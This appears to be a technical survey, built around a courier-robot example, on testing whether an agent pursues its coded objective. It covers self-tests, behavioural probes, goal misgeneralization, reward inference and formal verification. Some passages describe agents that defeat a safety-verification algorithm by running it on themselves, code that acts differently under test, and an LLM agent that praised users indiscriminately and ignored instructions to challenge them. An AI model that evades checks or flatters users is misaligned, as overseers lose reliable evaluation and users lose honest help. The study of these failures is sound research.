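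One clear failure is enough to refute the claim that the behaviour would always change suitably, but an agent can seem to fail for several reasons even when it is pursuing the new objective. Suppose the robot's map wrongly lists route A as using only 4 units of energy. With the weight at 1, A then scores 6 by the robot's own predictions, so the robot is right to prefer it to B, which scores 3. The tester should therefore work out the expected action from the copy's own world model. The planner may also have run out of time before it considered B.

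The edit may also have failed to reach the part of the agent that chooses actions. If the robot calculates its route scores overnight and stores them, editing U at noon has no effect until the next night. Leaving everything else alone can be a mistake here, because the stored scores should change along with U. Some learning systems are designed this way, with an "actor" that picks actions and a "critic" that estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues show that the actor responds to changes in the environment only through the critic. An auditor who held the critic fixed would see no response and might wrongly conclude that the whole system was unresponsive.

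Finally, the copy may differ from the robot on the street. It has the same software but not the worn motor or dirty camera. The simulator may leave out the garden gates that the collision-avoidance routine mishandles. The deployed robot's stored data also changes as it works, so a copy made on Monday won't quite match the robot on Friday. And a program can contain code that runs only in tests, or only outside them. Testers could reduce these differences by editing U on the real robot for a morning, but then customers would get the wrong service.

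### The five-and-ten problem

A robot with an exact readout of its own program might skip the copying and try to deduce what would happen if it acted differently. Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to explain how this can go wrong.

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its only goal is money. It has its own source code and that of its tiny universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It spends a long time searching for proofs about what it would get for each choice. If it proves that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

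Surprisingly, the agent can find a proof that favours taking the $5 over the $10. Let P be the statement: "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing." Suppose P had a proof. The agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of P would then be true, because taking the $5 yields $5. The second half would also be true, because the agent does not take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove this about itself. *Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic, says that if you can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then you can prove P. The agent therefore proves P, given enough time, and takes the $5. The reasoning is valid, though it sounds circular. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*.

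The same quirk of logic would make a self-test useless. The courier can read in its memory that its energy weight is 0.1, so it can prove both "if my energy weight is 1, I take route B" and "if my energy weight is 1, I take route A", because the first part of each statement is false. Any robot could pass an audit that accepted such proofs. Calculating the probability of each route given a weight of 1 doesn't help either, because the courier assigns that weight probability zero and the calculation would divide zero by zero.

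One proposed solution is for the agent to search for short proofs first, in the hope of finding the sensible proof before the spurious one. This works in the simple case, but spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. Another proposal relies on the agent never being quite certain about its hardware, so that no action has probability zero. Demski and Garrabrant reply that an agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still reason badly about that likely case. It may also get absurd answers. If it thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, it will conclude that turning right is a terrible idea because doing so would mean it was malfunctioning.

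*Epsilon-exploration* is a more promising remedy. The agent occasionally takes a random action that it could not have predicted, and over many similar situations it can learn what those actions lead to. However, an action taken once at random may have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy. For example, a security guard who steals on a random impulse may get away with it, but an interviewer who can judge character would never hire a guard with a policy of stealing.

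The practical answer for the courier is to build a copy whose energy weight is 1, so that nobody has to reason from a false assumption. Demski and Garrabrant observe that these problems look easy from outside, because anyone who can plug different agents into a situation has already separated the agent from the rest of the world. A robot that edits and runs a copy of itself takes this outside view. The separation fails if other things in the world respond to the robot's program. If the town's traffic lights used the courier's code to predict its route, a tester would have to decide whether to give the lights the edited code too.

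### Agents that defy their own predictions

Suppose the courier carries medicines, and its programmers worry about thieves. They add a rule that the robot must take whichever of routes A and B its self-test didn't predict. The robot can then never predict its own route correctly. Demski and Garrabrant compare this sort of situation to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong.

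More generally, no algorithm can predict every agent's choices. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) shows this by supposing that an algorithm could predict, for any agent, whether it will choose 0 or 1. Someone could then write an agent that runs the algorithm on itself and chooses the opposite of the prediction, which would make the prediction wrong. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026), which credits Wolpert with the general result, applies it to quantum control systems and attributes the obstacle to self-reference, not to quantum randomness. These results don't show that any particular courier is unpredictable. An ordinary courier never consults a forecast of its own route, so it can't use one to choose the opposite.

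The simplest solution is to keep the prediction from the agent. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out that arguments from self-reference do not rule out Alice predicting Bob, as long as she doesn't tell him the prediction. She could, for example, put it in a sealed envelope that he opens afterwards. For the courier robot, this means running the copy on an engineer's computer and withholding the result until the robot finishes its round.

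Testing from outside also avoids an infinite regress. If the robot tests a copy of itself before every decision, a faithful copy must test a copy of its own, and so on. Switching off the self-test inside the copy would end the regress, but the copy would then differ from the robot in the part that might change its decision.

Theorists have also looked for predictions that stay consistent even when the agent can see them. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes a hypothetical device that answers whether a program will output 1 with at least a given probability. If the true probability exactly equals the given one, the device may answer at random. Suppose a program queries the device about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability at least one half, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the device answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so there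 is no contradiction, but the prediction is no better than a coin toss.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It becomes nearly certain of its own probabilities to within a margin of error that shrinks towards zero. For the sentence "the probability you give this sentence today is below one half", its probabilities approach one half. This avoids the paradox, but neither approach gives much help to an auditor who wants to know which route the medicine courier will take.

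Testing from outside also has a limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can correctly label every agent safe or unsafe. The proof constructs an agent that runs the algorithm on itself, then acts unsafely if the label is "safe" and safely if the label is "unsafe". The algorithm is wrong about this agent in every situation. It doesn't matter who runs the algorithm or whether they keep the label secret, because the agent can work out the label itself. The same construction would defeat any algorithm meant to decide, for every agent, whether it tracks its coded objective. However, the agent must be able to run the tester's whole method, so a courier with neither the auditor's software nor the time to run it can't defeat the test this way.

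## What do behavioural probes reveal about the goal pursued?

A tester can swap an agent's objective only if the agent has one in its code. The courier that runs on a neural network has none, and an outside inspector may not have access to either robot's code. A behavioural probe doesn't require that access, because the tester changes only the robot's situation.

### Building a probe for the courier

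Suppose the courier has delivered one parcel to each of the same eight shops every day for six months. Both "deliver parcels" and "visit the usual addresses" would explain this behaviour. On an ordinary day, both goals lead to the same round, which delivers eight parcels for 10 units of energy and scores 8 − 1 = 7 under U, so observing more ordinary days would not help anyone decide between them.

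So the tester looks for a day on which the two goals lead to different behaviour. Suppose three of the shops have no parcel today and three houses on a new street have one each. A robot that follows U should skip the three shops and drive to the houses, delivering eight parcels for perhaps 12 units of energy and scoring 6.8. A robot that visits the usual addresses will make its normal round, deliver five parcels and bring three home, scoring 5 − 1 = 4. The 2.8-point gap matters because a slightly inaccurate planner could easily choose wrongly between two rounds with nearly equal scores. If the new street were up a hill and took 40 extra units of energy to reach, bringing the three parcels home would score higher under U, and the probe would show very little.

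An auditor with a simulator can automate this search by generating thousands of days, planning each one under both goals, and keeping the days with the widest gap in score.

The tester also has to rule out ignorance as an explanation. If the new street is missing from the robot's map, the robot will bring those parcels home whatever goal it pursues. Requesting a route to one of the houses from its navigation routine before the probe begins would show whether the street is on the map.

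One probe rarely disposes of every rival. "Visit the usual addresses" might mean the buildings or the customers in them, and the new street doesn't separate these. A day on which the baker has moved across town does:

| Goal | Ordinary day | Three new houses | Parcel for the baker, who has moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver parcels | Eight shops | Five shops, three houses | Goes to the new bakery |
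| Visit the usual buildings | Eight shops | Eight shops | Goes to the old bakery |
| Visit the usual customers | Eight shops | Eight shops | Goes to the new bakery |

Rajcic and Søgaard point out that this sort of refinement has no natural end. For any goal that one can describe with a list of conditions, there is another with one more condition on the list, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. A probe can only eliminate goals that somebody has thought of, or that happen to fail the same test. (How many probes are enough is a statistical question, which comes up later.)

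### Equal scores, different policies

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position* that measures of success, such as the robot's delivery figures, can't be enough on their own, because two agents with different policies may get the same score. In symbols, M(πA) = M(πB) although πA ≠ πB, where M is the measure of success and πA and πB are the policies. In one of their examples, two agents fix a bug and are scored on whether the repaired code passes all the tests. Agent A hard-codes the right answers for the cases that were failing, while Agent B finds and fixes the underlying fault. Both get full marks, but only B's code is likely to work on cases that the tests left out.

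In one robotics example, a simple oscillator that made a simulated robot walk without using any sensors was competitive with trained policies on the usual benchmarks. When researchers added sensor noise, the trained policies got much worse and the oscillator was unaffected. So when a probe separates two policies, the more responsive one doesn't necessarily do better.

Cherep and colleagues define a behavioural test as follows. Let φ be a property of the policy that one cares about, such as its strategy or its robustness. If two policies can have equal scores and different values of φ, then the score does not identify φ. A behavioural test B is a further measurement, taken from what the agents do, such that

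φ(πA) ≠ φ(πB) implies B(πA) ≠ B(πB)

For the replaying courier, which scored 0.975 on a round it never planned, φ could be whether the robot goes where the parcels are addressed, and B could be a day with parcels for new houses. The definition is demanding, since B must separate *every* pair of policies that differ in φ, and it doesn't include a method for finding such a test. An owner who cares only about results may still have reason to run one, because Cherep and colleagues argue that how an agent gets its results is often the best evidence of what results it will get when conditions change. This seems right for any firm that plans to move its robot to another town.

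### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran a classic probe of trained agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training it always lay at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

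In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to use them for a different goal. An auditor needs to distinguish this from an agent that loses its skills there. Langosco and colleagues tested a way to do so in a small grid world. They compared how probable an agent's path was if it was heading for a particular square with how probable it was if the agent was a "device" with no goal. One policy walked to where the goal used to be, and they calculated a 0.9999 probability that it was goal-directed. Another had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed, and its probability was 0.0674. The courier's auditors could look for the same contrast between a robot that makes its usual round efficiently with three undelivered parcels on board and one that drives in circles on the new street.

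Moving the coin still left two possible goals, "go right" and "go to the wall". To tell them apart, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. An agent seeking the wall should have stopped there or turned back. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through it every time.

Langosco and colleagues ran similar probes in mazes. After training an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, they offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Another agent earned points by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. It had trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

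The CoinRun agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so "ignored" slightly overstates the result. This doesn't necessarily mean the agent was pursuing the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, reports a 3.63% overperformance by its own standard agent and says that agent may only have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure, then found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. According to the 2023 follow-up, an agent that used a method called ACE behaved correctly. It first trained with coins at the right-hand end, then continued learning in the test levels,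 where it received no information about rewards.

These experiments used small networks in simple games, and they don't measure how often current agents misgeneralize. They show that an agent can be trained on a correct reward, score well in training and be obviously competent, yet still pursue the wrong goal, and that moving one object can reveal this.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out a reward function from the actions of whoever is pursuing it. Even unlimited probes of behaviour would not single out one reward function, because many reward functions make any given policy optimal, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell explained in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). These always include the function that is zero everywhere, since it makes every policy equally good, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points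 out. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to pick one answer, but the agent's actual goal may be a different one.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling U or adding 5 to it changes none of the robot's choices, so an auditor doesn't need to know which version it has. Probes can resolve other ambiguity, provided the robot is a perfect planner. If we could watch it act optimally under every possible set of rules for what actions cause, we could rule out every goal that would require different behaviour under any of them.

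A bit of randomness in an agent's choices can make its reward easier to infer. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents that trade off reward against keeping their choices varied. Such an agent sometimes takes the second-best option, and does so more often when it is nearly as good as the best, so an observer can use the frequencies to estimate how much better one option is than another. They show that observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments, or in one environment under two different discount rates, can be enough to recover the reward.

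Real agents make systematic mistakes, however, and this creates a worse problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide whatever produces behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy:

π = p(R)

An observer who sees only the policy π has to guess both the planner and the reward function. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. A planner that ignores its reward function and always produces π is enough to prove this. Someone could therefore claim that the courier's reward function favours crashing into the river, and that its planner is so bad at pursuing this that it delivers parcels instead.

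Most people would reject this because it is far-fetched. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't reliably help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation, and find that some of the simplest are useless:

- The agent has no preferences, and its planner always produces this policy.
- The agent gets a point whenever it does what it in fact does, and its planner takes whichever action gives the most points right away.
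- The agent *loses* a point whenever it does what it in fact does, and its planner takes whichever action gives the fewest points.

The explanation we would accept, with a sensible goal and a realistic list of biases, probably needs a longer program. This part of the argument is about humans and is less rigorous than the theorem. Program length also depends on the programming language, so the argument requires assuming a "reasonable" one.

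A planner can also systematically choose the worst option by its own scoring, as in the courier robot whose reversed signs and backwards search cancelled each other out. That robot contains −U and picks the route with the *lowest* score, while an ordinary robot with the same map contains U and picks the highest. Each can take the long loop, take the short loop or stay at the depot. On a normal day, the long loop delivers 10 parcels using 10 units of energy, and the short loop delivers 8 using 2. On a windy day, headwinds raise the long loop's energy use to 30 but leave the short loop's at 2. In a storm, they raise the figures to 120 and 95.

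| Day | U for long, short, depot | −U for long, short, depot | Honest robot (highest U) | Perverse robot (lowest −U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9, 7.8, 0 | −9, −7.8, 0 | Long loop | Long loop |
| Windy | 7, 7.8, 0 | −7, −7.8, 0 | Short loop | Short loop |
| Storm | −2, −1.5, 0 | 2, 1.5, 0 | Stays in | Stays in |

The robots respond to the weather in exactly the same way. Adding more days to the table cannot distinguish them, because the option with the highest U always has the lowest −U. Making the planners unreliable wouldn't help either if each tends to err in proportion to how close its options are in value, since the robots would then make the same mistakes equally often. Simplicity doesn't favour the honest robot by much, because adding two minus signs to one robot's program turns it into the other's.

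Yet only the honest courier tracks the objective in its own program. Cherep and colleagues' behavioural tests can't distinguish the couriers either, because φ is a property of the policy and the couriers share the same policy.

### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann's results concern an observer who knows only the policy. An auditor who has the source code can also see that one robot maximises U and the other minimises −U. If reading the code isn't enough, the auditor can give both robots the same new objective, which will make them act differently. I think these checks solve the sign problem for an agent with a handwritten objective and planner.

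It does rely on a division that the programmers made. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that one cannot infer a goal from a policy without *normative assumptions* about what counts as a plausible reward or as roughly rational planning. The courier's programmers supplied theirs when they put the objective in one file and the planner in another. If a compiler, the software that turns source code into instructions for the processor, removed the two minus signs because they cancel, both robots would run identical instructions, and only the source code would show that one of them was perverse.

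Trained agents are harder to interpret, because even their own estimates of reward can mispredict what they do. The CoinRun agent had an actor and a critic, and the critic's estimates of future reward were the nearest thing in it to a written score. Langosco and colleagues compared these estimates on 950 images of the game. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, they peaked just before the character passed through. Anyone who took them for the agent's goal would have predicted that the character would stop at the wall, and would have been wrong all 114 times.

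Reading a network's internals can be very useful because it can suggest hypotheses about the network's goal that nobody would have thought of, such as a goal that refers to walls, but these hypotheses still need to be tested with a behavioural probe. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues expected that reverse-engineering a network's algorithms might one day reveal which quantities it pursues, in a way that holds up in new environments, but said this research was in its infancy. According to Cherep and colleagues, it is also difficult to turn findings about a network's internals into descriptions of behaviour that hold across situations. They propose alternating between the two methods, using behavioural tests to find a pattern and studying the internals to explain how the network produces it.

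### Scoring a policy against a known goal

An auditor who already has a candidate goal can ask a narrower question: how well does it predict what the agent does? MacDermott and colleagues' measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, answers this with a number. It starts with a family of imaginary agents that pursue a utility function U with varying competence. For a single decision, an imaginary agent chooses action d with probability

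πβ(d) ∝ exp(β × expected U of d)

The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the agent becomes ever more certain to take the best action. Among all policies that earn a given average utility, the one in this family is the most random, so the model assumes as little as possible beyond how well the agent does. The score of the real policy π is then

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log πβ(D) − log(1/n) ) ]

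where the sum runs over the agent's decisions, D is the action it takes, n is the number of actions available, and E averages over what the agent really does. In words, we find the imaginary agent that best predicts the real one, then measure how much better it predicts than random guessing.

For example, a courier robot might choose between two routes each morning. One is better by a fixed amount, but which one varies from day to day, and the robot picks the better route 90% of the time. With the best-fitting β, the model also gives the better route a probability of 0.9. Using natural logarithms, its average log-probability is 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 = −0.325. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.693, so the robot's score is 0.368 per morning. Over ten mornings, nine of them on the better route, the total is 3.68, which means the robot's record is about 40 times as probable if it pursues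 U with that level of competence as if it tosses a coin.

The score therefore measures evidence, and a low one can have several causes. The goal may be easy. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a grid world with a cliff along one edge by enlarging the target area from one square per side to four. The agent's policy was optimal every time, but its score for that target fell as the area grew, because more policies would have done well. An agent may also be pursuing a goal nobody measured, and the researchers warn that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. An outdated map could also make the courier take the worse route half the time. Its score would then be zero even if its planner responded perfectly to every change in U, because the formula assumes that mistakes are random and become rarer the more they reduce U on the true map.

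An agent's goal is also harder to infer from its behaviour when other agents are present. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, the other can't tell whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and neither can an observer who scores each move separately.

High scores also need careful interpretation. If the candidate goals may refer to the agent's own actions, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because the goal of doing exactly that predicts its behaviour perfectly. MEG also describes behaviour only in the situations the agent meets, so a courier could score very well on U through six months of ordinary days and still drive past the new street.

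### Agents that get their goals in writing

Many recent agents are language models that get their goals as written instructions. These are not strictly coded objectives, because no planner computes a score from them, but an auditor can still compare them with the agent's behaviour. Cherep and colleagues have built a tool for this that intercepts web pages on their way to a shopping agent and changes one feature at a time, such as a price, a rating or a nudge towards one product. They report that state-of-the-art agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to every feature they varied. Users may want an agent to be sensitive to price, but sensitivity to a nudge is harder to justify unless the user asked for the product being promoted.

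The most detailed audit of this type, *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027), covers all 17,930 turns of real conversations between 185 people and a career-reflection agent. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in two studies during 2025. Two human coders labelled a sample of turns by what each one did, such as praising the user or raising a doubt. The rest were labelled by language models that had matched the coders' judgments well enough. The trial's designers had rewritten the agent's instructions between the studies, so the audit could also check which behaviours changed when the instructions did.

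| Behaviour | Study 1: instruction and result | Study 2: instruction and result |
|---|---|---|
| Reply of at most two sentences | Avoid long replies: 24% of turns | Use one or two sentences: 72% |
| Advice | Offer suggestions: 20% | No instruction: 8% |
| Praise or reassurance | Don't overdo it: 84% | Don't validate automatically: 52% |
| Several questions at once | Ask one at a time: 39% | No such rule: 42% |
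| Challenging the user | No instruction: 1.1% | Ask gently challenging questions: 1.2% |

In the last row, the agent challenged users in 1.2% of its turns when instructed to and in 1.1% when not. More than half of the users in Study 2 completed all four sessions without being challenged. The agent's praise was nearly as unresponsive to what users did. It praised them about half the time whether they were exploring options, describing a problem or typing a minimal answer, and this rose to 67% only after they had committed to something.

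Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules that one can check by counting. But it didn't follow all of those. In Study 1, it kept asking several questions at once, and only 7% of sessions reached the required fifteen responses from the user. In Study 2, 82% of replies early in a session kept to the two-sentence limit, compared with 62% after the fifteenth turn, so an auditor who tested only the start of a conversation would have overestimated compliance.

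The users changed along with the instructions, from students to a national sample, which weakens the comparison between the studies. The human coders also agreed least on the label "challenge", with a kappa of 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is partly because challenges were so rare, since agreeing that something is absent adds little to kappa. I doubt that better coding would raise the 1.2% to anything like compliance. The researchers call the figures a dated baseline and recommend repeating the measurement on newer models.

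Even a perfect count would show only that the agent wasn't doing what it had been told, not why. It may have been trying to please people or to get through the script, or it may not have recognised when a plan deserved a challenge. The researchers could not test whether it went along with bad ideas, because there is no objective way to score a stranger's choice of career. A probe could avoid this problem by having an actor play the user and present a plan with a known flaw, such as applying to a course that closed last year. An agent that helps with the application without mentioning the closure may be trying to please, or may not know that the course has closed, so the tester should first ask it in a separate conversation whether the course is still open.

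## Can the planner be verified against the objective?

Self-tests and probes cover only the situations that somebody tries. A mathematical proof can cover every situation of a certain kind at once, so engineers sometimes try to prove that a planner serves its objective. For the courier robot, they could aim to prove any of three claims:

- **This plan reaches the goal.** Today's round delivers all the parcels before the battery runs out. The proof concerns one plan.
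- **This plan is the best available.** No other round scores higher under U, so the proof has to rule out every alternative.
- **The planner always returns such plans.** This has to hold for any list of parcels, so the proof concerns the planner's program.

### Checking one plan

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, because the checker doesn't have to search. Planning researchers usually write problems in PDDL, a standard language for listing the starting facts, the goal and the available actions. Each action has preconditions and effects. Dropping parcel 7 at the bakery, for example, requires that the robot is at the bakery with parcel 7 on board. The action deletes the fact that the parcel is on board and adds the fact that the parcel is at the bakery. A *plan validator* goes through the plan one action at a time, checking the preconditions and updating the facts, and then checks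 whether the goal holds at the end.

*A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) reports bugs in VAL, a widely used plan validator. If an action requires a relation to hold between objects named OA and OB, VAL treats the requirement as met when the relation holds between O and AOB instead, probably because both pairs of names spell OAOB when run together. As a result, VAL can approve a plan that doesn't work. This bug never appeared on the standard competition problems, but VAL crashed on 111 of them.

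Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote a replacement in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks mathematical proofs. They first defined a valid plan in 50 lines, compared with roughly 224 lines for the same job in VAL. Those 50 lines are easy to read but a computer can't run them directly, so they also wrote a fast program and proved that it always agrees with the definition:

check_plan(P, π) succeeds ⇔ P is a well-formed problem and π is a valid plan for P

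The verified validator runs about as fast as VAL. Its users still have to trust that its definition of a valid plan is right, that Isabelle is sound, and that the unverified code for reading the input files works. Abdulaziz and Lammich reduced the risk of a wrong definition by proving some sanity checks, for instance that carrying out a well-formed plan never produces a malformed state.

The courier's owner can't learn from a validator whether a plan is any good, because a round that visits every address by the longest possible route would also pass.

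### Ruling out better plans

Showing that a plan is the best available means ruling out plans that nobody has looked at. Sometimes the planner can supply a short certificate that rules them out. Suppose the courier's navigation routine sends it from the depot to the bakery via the mill and the market, using 3 + 1 + 4 = 8 units of energy. The routine also assigns 0 to the depot, 3 to the mill, 4 to the market and 8 to the bakery.

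| Street | Energy used | Rise in number |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to mill | 3 | 3 |
| Depot to market | 5 | 4 |
| Mill to market | 1 | 1 |
| Mill to bakery | 7 | 5 |
| Market to bakery | 4 | 4 |

On every street, the number rises by no more than the energy used. The number rises from 0 to 8 along any route to the bakery, so every route must use at least 8 units, and the robot's route is therefore the best on this map. The check takes one pass through the table and doesn't depend on how the routine found the answer.

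Whole delivery rounds are harder, and nobody knows a kind of certificate that stays short for all of them. The most general method comes from Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, and it certifies that a problem has no solution. The certificate is a set of states S that meets three conditions:

1. S contains the starting state.
2. S contains no state in which the goal holds.
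3. No action leads from a state in S to a state outside S.

A planner can certify that a problem is unsolvable by giving a set of states, S, that contains the start but no goal state and that no action can leave. Every plan then stays in S, so none reaches the goal. For example, if the town's only bridge is closed and the robot has a parcel for the far bank, S can be all the states in which both robot and parcel are on the near bank. There may be billions of these, but a short formula describes them all, and the checker works with the formula. Every unsolvable problem has such a certificate, because S can be the set of all states reachable from the start, but the formula for that set may be impractically long.

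Eriksson and colleagues leave action costs out of their method, but an engineer can often turn a question about cost into one about solvability. Suppose the robot plans to deliver all ten of its parcels for 10 units of energy, scoring 9. If energy comes in whole units, the robot can only beat this by delivering all ten on 9 units or fewer, because nine parcels can't score more than 9 even if it uses no energy. So the engineer can give the robot in the planning problem a 9-unit battery and ask for a certificate that no plan delivers all ten.

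Planners can't always produce these certificates in time. Eriksson and colleagues tested two versions of a planner on a collection of unsolvable problems, with a limit of 30 minutes and 2 GiB of memory per problem. The verifier had the same memory limit but four hours.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Problems recognised as unsolvable | 212 | 223 |
| Certificates produced | 136 | 191 |
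| Certificates confirmed | 123 | 155 |

Every certificate that the verifier finished checking was valid. But the first version had no confirmed certificate for 89 of the 212 problems it had judged, so a missing certificate isn't evidence that a better plan exists.

These claims need checking. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) used a verified method to test a leading planner and found that it sometimes wrongly reported that no plan of a certain length existed. A courier with this fault might take a 10-unit round when a 9-unit one was available. The certificate checkers can have bugs too. The project *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning* addresses this with a checker proved correct in Lean 4, another proof language.

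### Checking answers instead of programs

In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of *program checking*, which tests each answer a program gives instead of proving the whole program correct. A checker receives a program P and an input, and it may also run P on other inputs. If P is right on every input, the checker must accept its answer. If P's answer to this input is wrong, the checker must reject it with high probability. If P is right here but wrong elsewhere, the checker may accept or reject. Blum and Kannan also required the checker to do less work than P, so that it couldn't be a second copy of P with the same bugs.

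The classic example is Rūsiņš Freivalds' check of a matrix product. Suppose a program multiplies two n × n grids of numbers, B and C, and claims that the answer is A. The usual method of multiplying them takes about n³ steps. Instead of repeating the multiplication, the checker picks a random list v of n numbers and tests whether

Av = B(Cv)

This takes only about n² steps, because the checker never multiplies one grid by another. *Checking Matrix Multiplication* (Ragab, 2016) presents a version in which each number in v is 1 or −1 with equal probability.

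Let B have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let C have rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The true product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8). Suppose the program returns (4, 4) and (11, 9), so that both numbers in the second row are too high by 1. There are four possible choices of v:

| v | B(Cv) | Av | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 20) | Error caught |
| (1, −1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | Error missed |
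| (−1, 1) | (0, −2) | (0, −2) | Error missed |
| (−1, −1) | (−8, −18) | (−8, −20) | Error caught |

The check misses this error half the time, and it misses no error more often than that. Let D = A − BC. If A is wrong, D has a non-zero entry d in some column j. The check can miss the error only if the row containing d, multiplied by v, gives zero. Fix every number in v except the one in position j. Changing that number from −1 to 1 changes the row's total by 2d, which isn't zero, so at most one of the two choices can make the total zero. A wrong answer therefore passes each round with probability at most 1/2, and passes 20 independent rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

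With n = 1,000, the usual method takes a billion multiplications, while 20 rounds of checking take about 60 million. The probability comes from the checker's own random choices, not from assumptions about which inputs are typical. So, unlike behavioural probes, the check gives a probabilistic guarantee that covers every wrong answer, even one from a program written to deceive the checker, as long as the program can't predict v.

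No similarly fast check can show whether an arbitrary plan is the best one, because the trick relies on matrix algebra. A planner therefore usually has to supply a certificate along with its plan.

### Proving the planner correct

The third claim concerns the planner itself. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) is an example of this approach. A Markov decision process is a planning problem in which each action leads to various states with known probabilities and earns a reward. One standard way to solve it, *value iteration*, starts with a guess V(s) at the value of each state s and repeatedly improves it:

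new V(s) = max over actions a of [ reward(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state) ]

Each pass multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ, the discount factor. If γ = 0.9 and the first guess is off by at most 100, the error is below 1 after 44 passes for any town layout. This bound makes a general proof possible. However, the method needs a table of every state. With twenty parcels, each delivered or not, there are more than a million combinations before the robot's position is included. Practical planners use shortcuts, and someone then has to prove that the shortcuts are safe or accept a weaker guarantee.

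### Agents with explicit goals

A correct planner is of little use if the rest of the agent doesn't follow its plans or gives it the wrong task. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) verifies the part of an agent that decides what to do. Its agents keep explicit lists of beliefs (entries in the program's memory) and goals, along with rules for acting on them. A *model checker* explores every possible execution of the program and tests whether a given statement always holds.

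Dennis and colleagues prove that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be bad. Proving that nothing bad will ever happen would require a model of the whole world. In one example, a robot searches collapsed buildings, represented as a 3 × 3 grid, for a trapped person. Whenever the robot consulted its sensors, the model checker tried both answers, "person here" and "nobody here". It established that the robot believes it can leave only if it believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty. It also established that a robot that never sees anyone will eventually believe it has visited every square.

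To get from these beliefs to an actual rescue, Dennis and colleagues had to add three assumptions:

- The sensors report a person exactly when the robot and the person are in the same square.
- The robot is in whichever square it believes it is in.
- The person doesn't move.

With these, they could prove that the robot finds the person. The proof fails without the last one, because the robot and the person could keep missing each other.

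They also verified agents that control satellites flying in formation. The engineers had already tested this code in simulation and on physical hardware, but model checking found gaps. For example, the agent had no rule for a thruster that broke after the agent had aborted its manoeuvre, or for one that broke again after a repair. The engineers added the missing rules.

The simplest satellite proof had 33 states and took 10 seconds. Allowing any of the three thrusters to break increased this to 16,609 states and nearly 79 minutes. One assumption was that whenever the agent requested a plan to reach its position, it would eventually get one, so the proof did not verify the planner itself. To verify the courier this way, engineers would need to show separately that its planner finds good rounds. They could then combine the two results.

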